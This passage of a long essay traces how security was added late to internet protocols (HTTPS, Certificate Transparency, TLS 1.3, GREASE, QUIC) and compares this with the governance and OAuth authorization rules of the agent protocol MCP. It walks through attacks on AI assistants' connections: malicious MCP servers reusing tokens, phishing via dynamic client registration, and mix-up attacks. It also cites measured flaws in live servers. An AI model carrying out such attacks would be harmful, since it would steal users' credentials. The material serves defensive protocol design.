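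The encrypted share in Firefox has stayed at around 80 percent worldwide since about 2020. ISRG suspects that much of the rest is traffic to private sites inside organisations. Chrome's data support this, since leaving out private sites raises the encrypted share on Linux from 84 to nearly 97 percent. CAs can't easily certify a private address such as 192.168.0.1, because thousands of networks use it and nobody owns it.

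### How a gatekeeper changes the calculation

A gatekeeper is a company large enough that others must follow its rules to reach its users. In the adoption formula used earlier, its threat adds a term:

s + b·f + g > c

Here g is what an organisation would lose if the gatekeeper turned its users away. It works like the government fine in the earlier example. With c at 10 and s at 2, as in that example, adopting is in the organisation's own interest once g is more than 8, regardless of what others do.

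Suppose a shop earns 200 a year from visitors who use a certain browser. The shop will adopt HTTPS if a warning drives away more than 4 percent of them. If free certificates cut c from 10 to 4, losing a little over 1 percent is enough. A hobby site that earns nothing has a g of nearly zero, so warnings have little effect on its owner. A hosting company that switches the site over automatically matters much more.

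A company that enforces security through its browser can be only as strict as its users will tolerate. In 2015, a browser that interrupted every HTTP connection would have interrupted more than half of all page loads, and its users would have ignored the warnings or changed browsers. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) calls the "Not secure" label the strongest warning that was practical while HTTP was common. But people overlooked the label, and it appeared only after the browser had made the connection. It never appeared when an HTTP address redirected immediately to an HTTPS page, even though an attacker could hijack the visit at that moment.

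In October 2026 Chrome started asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site over HTTP, though it doesn't keep asking about sites a person visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week. The stricter rule was bearable because HTTPS adoption was already high, and it will push adoption higher. A gatekeeper can therefore start with a mild rule and tighten it as adoption grows.

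HTTPS was also easier to retrofit than some other fixes, such as BGPsec. A website and a browser can protect their connection even if no other site does, whereas BGPsec needs every network on a path to take part. Browsers also supported HTTPS long before most sites did. The encrypted web is therefore good evidence that a gatekeeper can force late adoption of a fix that two parties can use on their own, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same for signed chains of delegation between agents.

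### Certificate Transparency and the power over issuers

Browser makers also have power over the CAs. A browser will normally accept a certificate for any domain from any CA it trusts, so one careless CA endangers every site. Attackers who obtained certificates from the Dutch CA DigiNotar could intercept connections to services such as Gmail.

Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. The CA submits each certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the certificate, and the browser looks for these timestamps when it connects. If a CA issues a certificate for Ana's bank to a stranger, the bank can find it in the logs and demand that the CA revoke it. The logs don't prevent the mistake, and the stranger may be able to use the certificate for some hours before anyone notices.

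CAs had little reason to volunteer for a system that publicises their errors, so browser companies made it compulsory. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack the timestamps. Apple and Mozilla later imposed similar rules. Almost no website would buy a certificate that doesn't work in Chrome, so for a CA, g is close to its entire income from websites.

An Indian CA, eMudhra, found this out in October 2026. A CA usually keeps a main "root" key and uses it to certify "intermediate" keys, which sign websites' certificates. On 17 October a researcher reported that eMudhra had generated eight intermediate keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could work them out and impersonate any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys that day, Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Chrome users didn't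 need to update their browsers, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

Google then removed one of eMudhra's roots from Chrome's list and announced that it would stop trusting new certificates under the other, using the log timestamps to tell new from old. It had no proof that the second root was unsafe. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra had failed to show convincingly that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the worldwide business of certifying websites. EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026) reports that India's government opened an investigation and described the effects on Indian websites as brief and limited.

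The companies' power doesn't extend to all software. Many programs other than browsers never check the lists of blocked certificates, so they kept trusting the eight keys until someone updated the software. An AI agent that fetches pages with a command-line tool may have been one of these programs.

Google's latest use of this power is larger. On 3 December 2026 it announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a common type, P-256, from 15 March 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, used the transparency logs to count the affected certificates and found that they made up about 23 percent of all unexpired ones. Most will expire before the deadline, so their owners need only renew them with a CA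 that has switched keys. Google has given the affected CAs 102 days to switch, whereas DNSSEC adoption is still below 10 percent after two decades.

### What the power costs

The usual argument against such power applies even if its holders aren't malicious. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) defines centralization as one entity, or a small group, being able to observe, control or charge for an internet function exclusively. It warns that a company in this position can deny service to others and stop people from trying new things without permission, and that its small mistakes can have very wide effects.

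Email is one of Nottingham's examples. SMTP lets anyone run a mail server without a central company's approval. But spam defences have become so complicated that running a server is now a burden, and many organisations use a large provider instead, which concentrates email among fewer operators. Sender authentication is part of the burden of running a server, although it also gives small operators a way to prove who they are.

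Suppose a sports club runs its own mail server for 300 members, half of whom use Gmail. If Google's filters wrongly treat the club's mail as spam, the club loses contact with 150 people. Hardly any Gmail users will notice the missing messages, so Google has little reason to look into a complaint from the club, and the club can't retaliate by refusing Gmail. Nottingham writes that a small operator in this position has "little recourse".

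A retrofit can also concentrate power in an organisation that nobody set out to make powerful. By APNIC's figures, Let's Encrypt supplies certificates to more than 60 percent of the sites that use encryption, or more than half of all websites. It charges nothing and has no shareholders, but if it failed for long, a very large number of sites would be unable to renew their certificates.

But HTTPS also took power away from internet providers and other companies that carry web traffic. Before it spread, they could read and alter web pages without telling the user or the website. Nottingham counts encryption among the techniques that limit such intermediaries. Browser makers gained control over certificates in exchange, but most users were probably better off.

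### Rivals, public rules and a good record

Defenders of the browsers can point out that Google shares this power with Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Each company decides which CAs to trust, and all four blocked eMudhra's keys within four days. CAs and browser makers also set common requirements for certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. Nottingham cites the forum as an example of how governance can limit the power of a necessary point of control, but warns that such bodies can be captured by the interests they govern.

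Competition between browsers protects their users better than it protects anyone else. A person who dislikes Chrome's warnings can install Firefox, but a CA needs all four major browser makers to accept its certificates, because website owners won't buy a certificate that fails in any of those browsers.

Their record is more reassuring. Encryption spread, the logs are open to everyone, and Google's P-256 rule affects Google most. Hurst, who founded Google's CA, Google Trust Services, calculates that it accounts for about two thirds of the affected certificates. Let's Encrypt, its much larger competitor, doesn't have to change anything. So Google probably wasn't using Chrome to help its own CA when it chose this rule.

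In the same case, outsiders have to take a lot on trust. US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use, and Mozilla wrote of a significant advance in breaking at least one widely used system. Nobody has published the advance. Secrecy may well be right, since the details could help attackers, but CAs must replace their keys by March without being able to judge the reason.

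### Who decides for AI agents

Agent protocols already have companies that could act as gatekeepers. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The AAIF also took over A2A in August 2026. At its launch, it described itself as neutral and open (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Its charter allows at most eight "platinum" members, and it has eight: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

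Bucknall and colleagues compare its rules, and MCP's own, with those of the IETF.

| | IETF | AAIF | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Several boards for technical direction, approval of standards and administration | A governing board and a technical committee | Two lead maintainers, above six core maintainers |
| Who chooses the leaders | A nominating committee of ten contributors, drawn at random each year | Each platinum member appoints one person to each body; all gold members share one board seat | Lead maintainer posts are reserved for founders; core maintainers join by invitation |
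| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | No turnover among the eight companies since launch | For life, in the case of lead maintainers |
| How the community can remove them | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee, also drawn at random, which needs a three-quarters majority | No procedure | No procedure |

The IETF uses a lottery to choose the people who pick its leaders, which makes it hard for a company to plan who they will be. Anyone can qualify, for example by attending three of the last five meetings. In the AAIF, which had 146 members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), a company's influence depends on its membership tier. The eight platinum members have a board seat each, the gold members jointly choose one representative to the board, and the silver and associate members have no seat. A gold membership cost $200,000, according to The Stack.

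For the AAIF's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, because they contributed the founding projects. One of MCP's lead maintainers also chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and MCP's lead and core maintainers each work for one of the AAIF's eight platinum members.

The IETF is less open in practice than in its rules. Companies pay employees to take part full time, and the most active tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say a confrontational culture keeps non-profit groups out. Still, IETF participants can remove a leader they have lost confidence in, which MCP participants can't do.

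Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that MCP's concentrated control might make it easier to secure. The people who wrote the web's standards could not enforce them, and browser makers took many years to do so. Several of the companies behind MCP also make the AI assistants that connect to its servers. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that their assistants would refuse servers without a certain protection, most operators who wanted to reach those companies' customers would have to add it. In the formula, g would be large from the first day. This argument is sound, though limited, and it weakens the claim that everything about MCP must be right before it spreads.

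It shows that these companies could enforce security, but not that they will. The lead maintainers could just as easily block a protection that was costly for their employers, or steer the protocol towards their employers' own products. Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of doing so. But in April 2026 Anthropic declined a proposed security fix that would have broken many existing servers, saying that application developers should handle the problem. That may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the small group in charge could overrule it.

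The defence of the browsers is also harder to apply to MCP. Browser makers make decisions about CAs separately, while the main companies behind MCP sit on the same board. MCP's specification and discussions are public, which helps, but the AAIF has no published policy on conflicts of interest. MCP also doesn't have a long record to judge. Dissatisfied developers can copy the code and start a rival protocol, but most of the companies they would need as backers already support MCP.

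Even if a young project needs firm leadership, it doesn't have to wait to make its leaders removable. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project also under the Linux Foundation, has a lead maintainer with similar authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. A rule like this wouldn't slow down an urgent security decision. MCP could adopt one at any time, although only its two lead maintainers may propose it.

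## Designing protocols so that they can still be changed

Google can drop P-256 keys from Chrome without waiting for a new protocol. When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it uses Transport Layer Security (TLS) to send the site a list of the signature methods it accepts, so sites and browsers can move to another type of key once both support it. Google announced its change about five months after the July 2026 edition of IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, which still requires software to support P-256 signatures by default.

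This suggests a middle course between building security in early and adding it late. Designers can make only a few parts permanent at the start and protect the ability to change the rest. They don't have to guess which safety features people will want in twenty years, and their successors can add one without replacing the whole protocol.

A protocol can lose the ability to change even if its specification allows changes. This is called ossification, and it happens when deployed equipment rejects anything unfamiliar. TLS is an unusually well-measured example.

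### How TLS lost the use of its version number

TLS version numbers continue from SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.0 is numbered 3.1 and TLS 1.2 is numbered 3.3. Under the original rules, a browser sent the highest number it supported, and the server replied with the highest that both supported. If a browser sent 3.3 to a server that supported only TLS 1.0, the server should have replied with 3.1, and the two would have used TLS 1.0.

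Some servers dropped the connection instead. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that their developers had no warning of the mistake, because it broke only connections that offered a version nobody used yet.

Browser makers discovered the fault when they introduced TLS 1.2. They could let some websites break, wait for the servers to be fixed, or have the browser retry with an older version. The servers were still faulty a year after TLS 1.2 came out, so most browser makers chose to retry with successively older versions, as far back as SSL 3.0. A browser couldn't tell a faulty server from an attacker interrupting the connection, so attackers on the network could force it down to SSL 3.0. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that revealed encrypted information sent over SSL 3.0. Few connections normally used that version any more, but the retries put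 most of the web at risk. Browser makers turned off SSL 3.0, then Firefox stopped the insecure retries in 2015 and Chrome did the same in 2016.

The designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server operators had learned from this, so they numbered the new version 3.4. Internet scans then found that more than 3 percent of servers failed when they received that number. At that rate, someone who visited 30 random sites would find about one of them broken, and would probably blame the browser.

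David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, proposed leaving the old version field at 3.3 and listing the real versions in an extension, an optional labelled entry in the browser's first message. Most servers already ignored extensions they didn't recognise, so they fell back to TLS 1.2 as they should.

### The equipment in between

In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and far more connections failed than expected. The main cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks place between users and websites to inspect or filter traffic. Their makers had tested them against existing traffic and assumed that fields that never varied would stay fixed.

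Sullivan gives success rates from the first trials and from later ones with a redesigned TLS 1.3.

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, first design | 97.8% | 96.1% | −1.7 |
| Chrome to Gmail, first design | 98.3% | 92.3% | −6.0 |
| Firefox, redesigned | 98.42% | 98.37% | −0.05 |
| Chrome, redesigned | 98.6% | 98.8% | +0.2 |

The exact size of the problem is uncertain. Rescorla (2017), in *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, put the extra failures at about 1.5 percent for Firefox and 3.4 percent for Chrome, and reported very few for Facebook. The three companies used different methods and different mixes of home, office and mobile users. But the extra failures almost disappeared in both browsers after the redesign.

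The redesign makes the start of a TLS 1.3 connection look like a TLS 1.2 connection that is resuming after a break:

1. The browser puts 3.3 in the old version field and the versions it really supports in an extension.
2. It adds a made-up session number, which TLS 1.2 used for resuming connections and TLS 1.3 doesn't need.
3. The server copies the session number into its reply, also puts 3.3 in the old field, and gives the version it has chosen in an extension of its own.
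4. Both sides send an obsolete message that used to announce the start of encryption. Each ignores the other's.

A middlebox that expects TLS 1.2 usually lets this through. Rescorla called the changes a bit annoying but basically superficial, since they didn't affect the cryptography. Chrome and Firefox then turned TLS 1.3 on for everyone, and its share of connections at Cloudflare rose from 0.06 percent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 percent about five months later.

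The original TLS version field has ossified, probably permanently. Engineers were still able to deliver a major security upgrade, after a delay of more than a year, because they could change another part of the message.

### Sending nonsense on purpose

Benjamin also wanted to find faulty software before anyone needed the feature it would break. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves 16 numbers in each of several TLS lists and guarantees that they will never mean anything. The name GREASE comes from Adam Langley's comparison of an unused part of a protocol to a door hinge that rusts shut.

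Suppose Ana's browser supports TLS 1.3 and 1.2. It picks one of the reserved numbers at random and offers three versions: the meaningless one, 1.3 and 1.2. A correct server skips the first and chooses 1.3, but a faulty server rejects the whole message. Its developer will probably notice the fault the first time they test the server with a popular browser, rather than years later when thousands of copies are running. If a server accepts the meaningless version, the browser must end the connection.

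If a connection fails, the browser should not retry without the reserved number, because the faulty server would then appear to work. Benjamin also warns against varying too much between connections. Suppose a server has a bug that appears only when the meaningless entry is in one of ten possible positions. A browser that picks a new position every time fails on 10 percent of connections. If it retries once, users see only 1 percent fail, and the developer may blame the network. A browser that keeps one position for a whole release has a 90 percent chance of missing the bug, but if it hits the bug, every connection fails.

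GREASE has found faults in TLS, but it has limits. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) describes it as superficial because it only imitates the use of an extension and exercises a small part of the software. The paper also says that GREASE can't protect the old way of choosing a TLS version, in which the browser sent a single number. A made-up high number could later have become a real version that the browser didn't support.

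It can also miss faults that involve a specific number. Some printers contained a security library that used extension number 40 for its own experiment. Drafts of TLS 1.3 used 40 for something else, so the printers failed even if they ignored every reserved number correctly. The final standard uses 51 instead.

### Hiding what should stay changeable

Middleboxes can't depend on protocol information they can't read. QUIC, a transport protocol that began at Google and does much the same job as TCP, therefore encrypts most of its control information, including the packet numbers and acknowledgements that TCP sends unencrypted. It also lets a receiver detect whether a device has altered a packet in transit.

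QUIC's designers also published a short list of what will never change. *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC* (Thomson, 2021) fixes one bit that gives the type of header, a 32-bit version number, and two connection IDs with their lengths in the packets that set up a connection. In the shorter packets that follow, it fixes only the first bit and the receiver's connection ID, which lets packets reach the right connection even if Ana's phone changes address as she leaves home. Everything else may differ in a later version. Thomson acknowledges that the first version still has many visible traits that equipment makers could mistake for permanent ones.

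The main objection to encrypted headers comes from network operators. They can use TCP's sequence numbers to find where packets are being lost, but QUIC exposes much less of this information. This makes packet loss harder for operators to locate, while most of the benefit goes to the companies at either end of the connection that want to change the protocol.

The objection may be stronger for AI agents. A company may want a checkpoint that reads each request its agents send and stops dangerous ones, which is impossible if only the agent and the tool can read the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become more open to intermediaries. In a preview of its July 2026 version, the project said that each web request must name the operation and the tool in its header, so that a gateway can route or limit requests without reading the rest. Gateways could depend on those headers and make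 them hard to change. The risk is smaller than it was with TLS, because a server's operator often runs the gateway too and can update both.

### Preventing forced downgrades

An upgrade usually leaves the old version running alongside the new one for years. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) warns that an attacker can then force two parties onto the weaker version by pretending that one of them doesn't understand the stronger one. The POODLE attack depended on this kind of trick.

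TLS 1.3 lets a browser detect when an attacker has forced a connection onto an older version. Suppose Ana's browser offers her bank TLS 1.3 and 1.2, and an attacker on the café's wifi deletes 1.3 from the offer. The bank's server supports both but receives an offer of only 1.2, so it agrees to that. The server's reply always includes 32 random bytes. A server that supports 1.3 but has agreed to 1.2 must replace the last eight with a fixed marker, the letters DOWNGRD followed by a byte set to 1. Ana's browser finds the marker, which shows that the server supports 1.3, and ends the connection.

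In most forms of TLS 1.2 the server signs the random bytes, so the attacker can't erase the marker unnoticed. The marker gives no protection with static RSA, an older method that has no such signature. Both sides also check a code calculated from all the messages that opened the connection, which should reveal other changes.

QUIC's message for proposing another version is not authenticated when it arrives. If a program changes version because of the message, Thomson requires it to authenticate the message's contents afterwards.

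The TLS marker works only because TLS 1.2 already had a signature to protect it. If a protocol's first version authenticates nothing, an attacker can remove any sign that a better version was available. Designers therefore have good reason to include some authentication from the start, even if they want to leave everything else open.

### Extension points need use

Thomson and Pauly argue that people can rely on an extension point (any place where a protocol allows additions) only if they keep using it. Several cases in their paper support this.

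The email header, where DKIM puts its signatures, is the clearest success. A mail program has to read header lines to deliver anything, and new ones keep appearing, so it has to handle lines it doesn't recognize. The Domain Name System was much less flexible. Its software handled unfamiliar record types so badly that a new type took years to become usable. SPF's designers therefore put their lists of mail servers in a general-purpose text record.

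TLS has an extension in which the browser names the site it is connecting to. The format allows several kinds of name, but the IETF has only standardised domain names. Software now handles the extension so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another kind. The designers of IPv4 reserved a block of about 268 million addresses for unspecified future use. Nobody has managed to bring them into use, despite the shortage of addresses.

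Thomson and Pauly also compare two additions to TCP. Multipath TCP lets a connection use several routes at once. If a middlebox blocks it, the connection continues as ordinary TCP, so engineers could deploy it wherever it worked. TCP Fast Open, which speeds up new connections, needed almost every network to accept it, and the very few that rejected it were enough to prevent its deployment. Falling back quietly is fine for a feature that improves speed but dangerous for a security feature, because an attacker can cause the fallback.

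With enough effort, engineers can make a blocked extension point usable again. Some Domain Name System (DNS) servers rejected an extension called EDNS, so other software worked around them for years. In 2019 the main DNS developers and operators removed the workaround on an agreed date. This took a great deal of coordination, and a small number of servers became unreachable for most users.

These cases weaken the argument for reserving a field for an agent's identity and deciding later what goes in it. Thaler gives the "security" field in the first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, as an example of a mechanism that caused trouble because its designers didn't know how people would use it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the field cost 1 and cut the cost of a later retrofit from 50 to 20, with a 60 percent chance that the retrofit would be necessary.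 If the field still works when needed with probability w, and is useless otherwise, the expected cost is

1 + 0.6 × (20w + 50(1 − w)) = 31 − 18w

Doing nothing has an expected loss of 30, so reserving the field is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of working. Building the full feature at once has an expected loss of 15 if there is a 10 percent chance that the design is wrong. Reserving the field is better only if its chance of working is above 89 percent, which is optimistic for a field nobody has used. Reserving a field is therefore a low-effort precaution, but a poor substitute for a security feature whose design people already understand well.

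### Planning the switch

Even if the software tolerates a new version, people have to install it. Everyone can switch on the same day, as ARPANET's users did in 1983, or the two versions can run side by side for a time. Thaler considers a same-day switch impractical when many organisations are involved. Running both means paying for two systems, and the old version may keep spreading, which makes it harder to remove.

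He recommends writing a plan that covers what people are running now, what each group would gain or lose, and what has to happen before each phase begins. The plan should also explain how to measure progress, what to do if something goes wrong, and how to reach people who have never heard of the IETF. For World IPv6 Day, companies agreed to turn IPv6 on for one day. Some found no problems and left it on. At the later World IPv6 Launch, the nonprofit Internet Society persuaded competitors to switch together, so none had to fear losing customers to a rival by going first.

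Thaler calls the IPv6 launch a success. It removed one reason for networks to delay adopting IPv6, but adoption was still slow because many networks gained too little from switching.

### What flexibility doesn't provide

GREASE, fixed fields and extension points keep a protocol open to change, but none of them authenticates a payment or limits what an agent may do. Someone still has to design those protections and get people to adopt them.

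Flexibility can even weaken security. Suppose Ana signs a permission for her agent, with an extension that limits payments to 1,000 dollars. If the bank's software ignores extensions it doesn't recognise, it will accept the permission, skip the limit and let the agent pay 9,000 dollars. Software can safely ignore an unfamiliar extension that makes an offer, such as a list of versions, but not one that imposes a restriction.

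Certificate issuers deal with this by marking some extensions as critical. Software that can't process a critical extension must reject the certificate. If Ana's permission worked the same way, the limit would hold, but the permission would be useless at any bank that hadn't upgraded, so the adoption threshold would return.

Some equipment may also be too hard to update, however flexible its protocols are. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) points out that AI models and tools change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in service for decades. It warns of "agentic ossification", in which early choices about identity, communication and safety could become permanent before anyone understands their effects. The article includes no measurements and mainly concerns physical machines, which are harder to replace than software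 agents. But a hospital that has to recertify a device after each update has a strong reason not to update it, even if the device's protocols have extension points.

### How MCP, A2A and C2PA compare

The three new standards already have some of the features that kept older protocols open to change.

| | MCP | A2A | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated version | On every request | On each agent's card | On parts of each signed record |
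| Extensions | Client and server each list the ones they support | The card lists them and can mark one as required | Records can hold custom entries, but nobody negotiates them |
| Replaceable algorithms | Mostly left to HTTPS and the login standards it builds on | A signature on a card names its algorithm | Each signature names its algorithm, from an approved list |

A2A's "required" mark works like the critical mark on a certificate. An agent can use it to deal only with those that understand a safety extension, but it then loses contact with the rest.

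MCP has made the most visible effort to plan for change. Its 2026 rules require at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. A proposed change to the standard can't become final until the shared test suite covers it. The project is also phasing in one security check. A login service can identify itself in its reply to a client, which helps prevent an attacker from passing off one service's reply as another's. Clients must now check this information if it is present, and in a future version they will be expected to reject replies without it. This is the kind of phased plan Thaler recommends, although the announcement gives no date or adoption level for starting the second phase.

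HTTPS prevents an outsider from changing the version number on an MCP request. But a malicious server can claim to support only an old version, so a client that depends on a newer protection has to refuse versions that lack it.

The announcement doesn't mention anything like GREASE. So far MCP has needed it less, because frequent revisions have forced developers to deal with real changes. The project wants the breaking changes of July 2026 to be exceptional, which will mean less work for developers, but also that the version mechanism will be used less. Clients could start listing a meaningless extension now, when it would expose faults in tens of thousands of servers rather than millions. A2A agents could do the same on their cards.

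Changing algorithms is harder for C2PA because its records are files. A browser and a website can agree on a new algorithm the next time they connect, but a camera signs a photograph once, and software written decades later may have to check that signature. C2PA allows signatures made with P-256 keys, the type that Chrome will stop trusting for CAs. If attackers learned to forge these signatures, camera makers could switch to another algorithm for new photographs. To trust an old photograph, software would need separate proof that it was signed before forgery became possible, such as a timestamp signed with an algorithm that was still secure.

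## How agent protocols acquired their security features

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) launched in November 2024 without a standard way for a server to check who was using it. Its *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core rules and let developers make their own arrangements. The project has since revised the protocol four times and added some protection each time, but a server that doesn't check who is using it still complies with the rules.

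### How MCP works

The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or coding tool. A client inside the host handles connections to servers. A server offers tools, which are actions the AI model can request, and may also offer data and ready-made prompts.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant when her next rent payment is due:

1. The client asks her bank's MCP server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
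2. The host passes this list to the model along with Ana's question.
3. The model picks a tool that lists payments and fills in the dates.
4. The client sends the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which answers Ana.

The model reads the tool's description and its result as text, just as it reads Ana's question.

A local server runs on Ana's computer, where the host starts it with a command and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over HTTP. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP's designers originally pictured a single application talking to a local server. This helps explain the missing authorization, because a program that Ana starts on her machine normally has her permissions already. As with ARPANET, the design suited its original setting. Remote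 servers are different because anyone on the internet may be able to connect to them.

### Logging in with OAuth

The optional authorization rules of March 2025 use OAuth, an existing standard that lets one application act on a person's account at another without learning the password. In its current form, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Ana's client sends a request without credentials. The bank's MCP server refuses it and names its authorization server, the service that logs people in and issues permissions.
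2. The client gets an ID that the authorization server will accept, and gives a callback address where it wants to receive the reply.
3. The client opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser, where she logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends her browser to the callback address with a short-lived code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

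A thief who intercepts the code could try to exchange it before the client does. A safeguard called PKCE prevents this. The client makes up a secret before step 3 and sends the authorization server only a value calculated from it. In step 5, the client must send the secret itself, which the thief doesn't have.

Step 2 caused the most trouble. In ordinary OAuth, a developer usually registers an application with each service in advance. As Model Context Protocol (2025) explains, MCP clients can't know every server in advance, and registering by hand would be a nuisance for users. The March rules therefore recommended dynamic registration, the automatic method mentioned earlier.

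### What the later revisions prevent

The June 2025 revision tied each token to one server. Suppose Ana connects her assistant to a recipe server and to her document store, and both use the same login service. A malicious recipe server could present the token it receives to the document store. The June rules require the client to name the server it wants a token for, and require servers to reject tokens issued for other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the November 2025 version of the rules, also forbids servers from passing the client's token to other services. It states that the binding depends on the authorization server supporting it.

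The main change in November was a new way to identify clients. Dynamic registration often let an attacker register a client under a familiar name, with his own website as the callback address. He could then send Ana a link to her bank's real login page. If she approved the request, the authorization code went to him. PKCE didn't prevent this, because he had started the process and knew the secret.

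Under the new method, a client's ID is a web address on its maker's domain. A document at that address lists the client's name and permitted callback addresses, and the authorization server refuses any callback address that isn't listed. The attacker can't add his website to a well-known assistant's document. He can still publish a document with a misleading name on his own domain, so Ana has to notice the wrong domain, as she does with email from a look-alike address.

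The rules describe another gap in the new method. A desktop client normally uses a callback address on the user's computer. A malicious program on the same computer can present the real client's ID and collect the code, while Ana sees the name of an assistant she trusts. The rules advise authorization servers to show an extra warning in such cases.

The July 2026 revision dealt with mix-up attacks. Suppose Ana's assistant connects to a malicious server, whose login service redirects her browser to the login page of her document store. She approves, and the document store's login service sends a code to her assistant. The assistant treats the code as coming from the attacker's service, so it sends the code there, together with the PKCE secret. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) consider such attacks more common in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers.

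The check on login services described earlier is meant to prevent this, because the client stops if the reply names a service other than the one it expected. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that login services include their names in replies. If a service omits its name and hasn't advertised support for the feature, the client skips the check and continues. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids clients from reusing one login service's credentials with another, and it marks dynamic registration as obsolete, though clients may still use it with older services.

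Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of July's six authorization changes was a new idea, because OAuth users had dealt with the same problems for years. The standard behind June's token binding dates from 2020. This weakens the case for waiting, at least for authorization, since MCP's designers didn't need years of experience with agents to learn that stolen tokens are dangerous. But dynamic registration was also an established standard, published in 2015, and it was the part that went wrong, because a method that works between companies that know each other can fail between strangers.

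### Required and optional rules

The table gives the status of the main rules as of July 2026.

| Rule | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A server asks for authorization | March 2025 | Optional |
| A remote server that asks for it follows MCP's OAuth rules | March 2025 | Recommended |
| Clients use PKCE | March 2025 | Required |
| Servers reject tokens issued for other servers | June 2025 | Required |
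| Clients identify themselves by a web address | November 2025 | Recommended |
| Login services name themselves in replies | July 2026 | Recommended |
| Clients check that name if it is present | July 2026 | Required |

"Required" here applies only to developers who choose to follow the OAuth rules, which are optional. Local servers shouldn't use these rules and should instead get their credentials from the computer they run on.

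MCP therefore falls between the two main views. Its authorization rules came within four months of launch, far sooner than anything comparable for email or routing. But they are optional, so each server's developer still has to decide whether to adopt them.

### What servers do in practice

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55 percent of 7,973 live remote servers let anyone see and call their tools. Another 30.45 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent used a fixed password or key. The researchers found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices, then contacted each one to check whether it used MCP. The paper appeared in May 2026 but gives no date for the scan.

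The 40.55 percent figure overstates the danger, because a server that only provides public information doesn't need a login. Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. The registration flaw mentioned earlier affected 115 of the 119 servers they tested, or 96.6 percent. They started with the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, since they could test those without registering by hand. Removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test left 119. Because they selected only servers that offered dynamic registration, the method with the flaw, the figure can't be applied to MCP servers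 in general, or even to all those that use OAuth.

Every server in this group had at least one flaw, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 flaws in total. The two most common types had different causes.

The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was letting an anonymous client register any callback address, which made the attack with the misleading link possible. The March 2025 rules required callback addresses to be on the user's computer or use HTTPS, but an attacker's website can easily use HTTPS. The rules also required servers to validate callbacks, but checking a callback against the registered one doesn't help if the attacker registered it. The weakness was in the design itself, and the November revision offered a better design.

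The next most common problem was that 81 servers accepted requests without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, although the rules had required clients to use it since March 2025. A further revision won't help if developers ignore the existing one. Honest clients can't easily enforce the requirement either. They must refuse to use a login service that doesn't advertise PKCE, but a service can advertise it and still accept an attacker's request without it. Someone has to test for this by sending the service a bad request, as Zhou and colleagues did.

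OAuth is often poorly implemented outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade attacks worked against 43 percent of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68 percent of the 119 MCP servers. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the problem seems to have carried over to MCP and become somewhat worse.

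### The dispute over local servers

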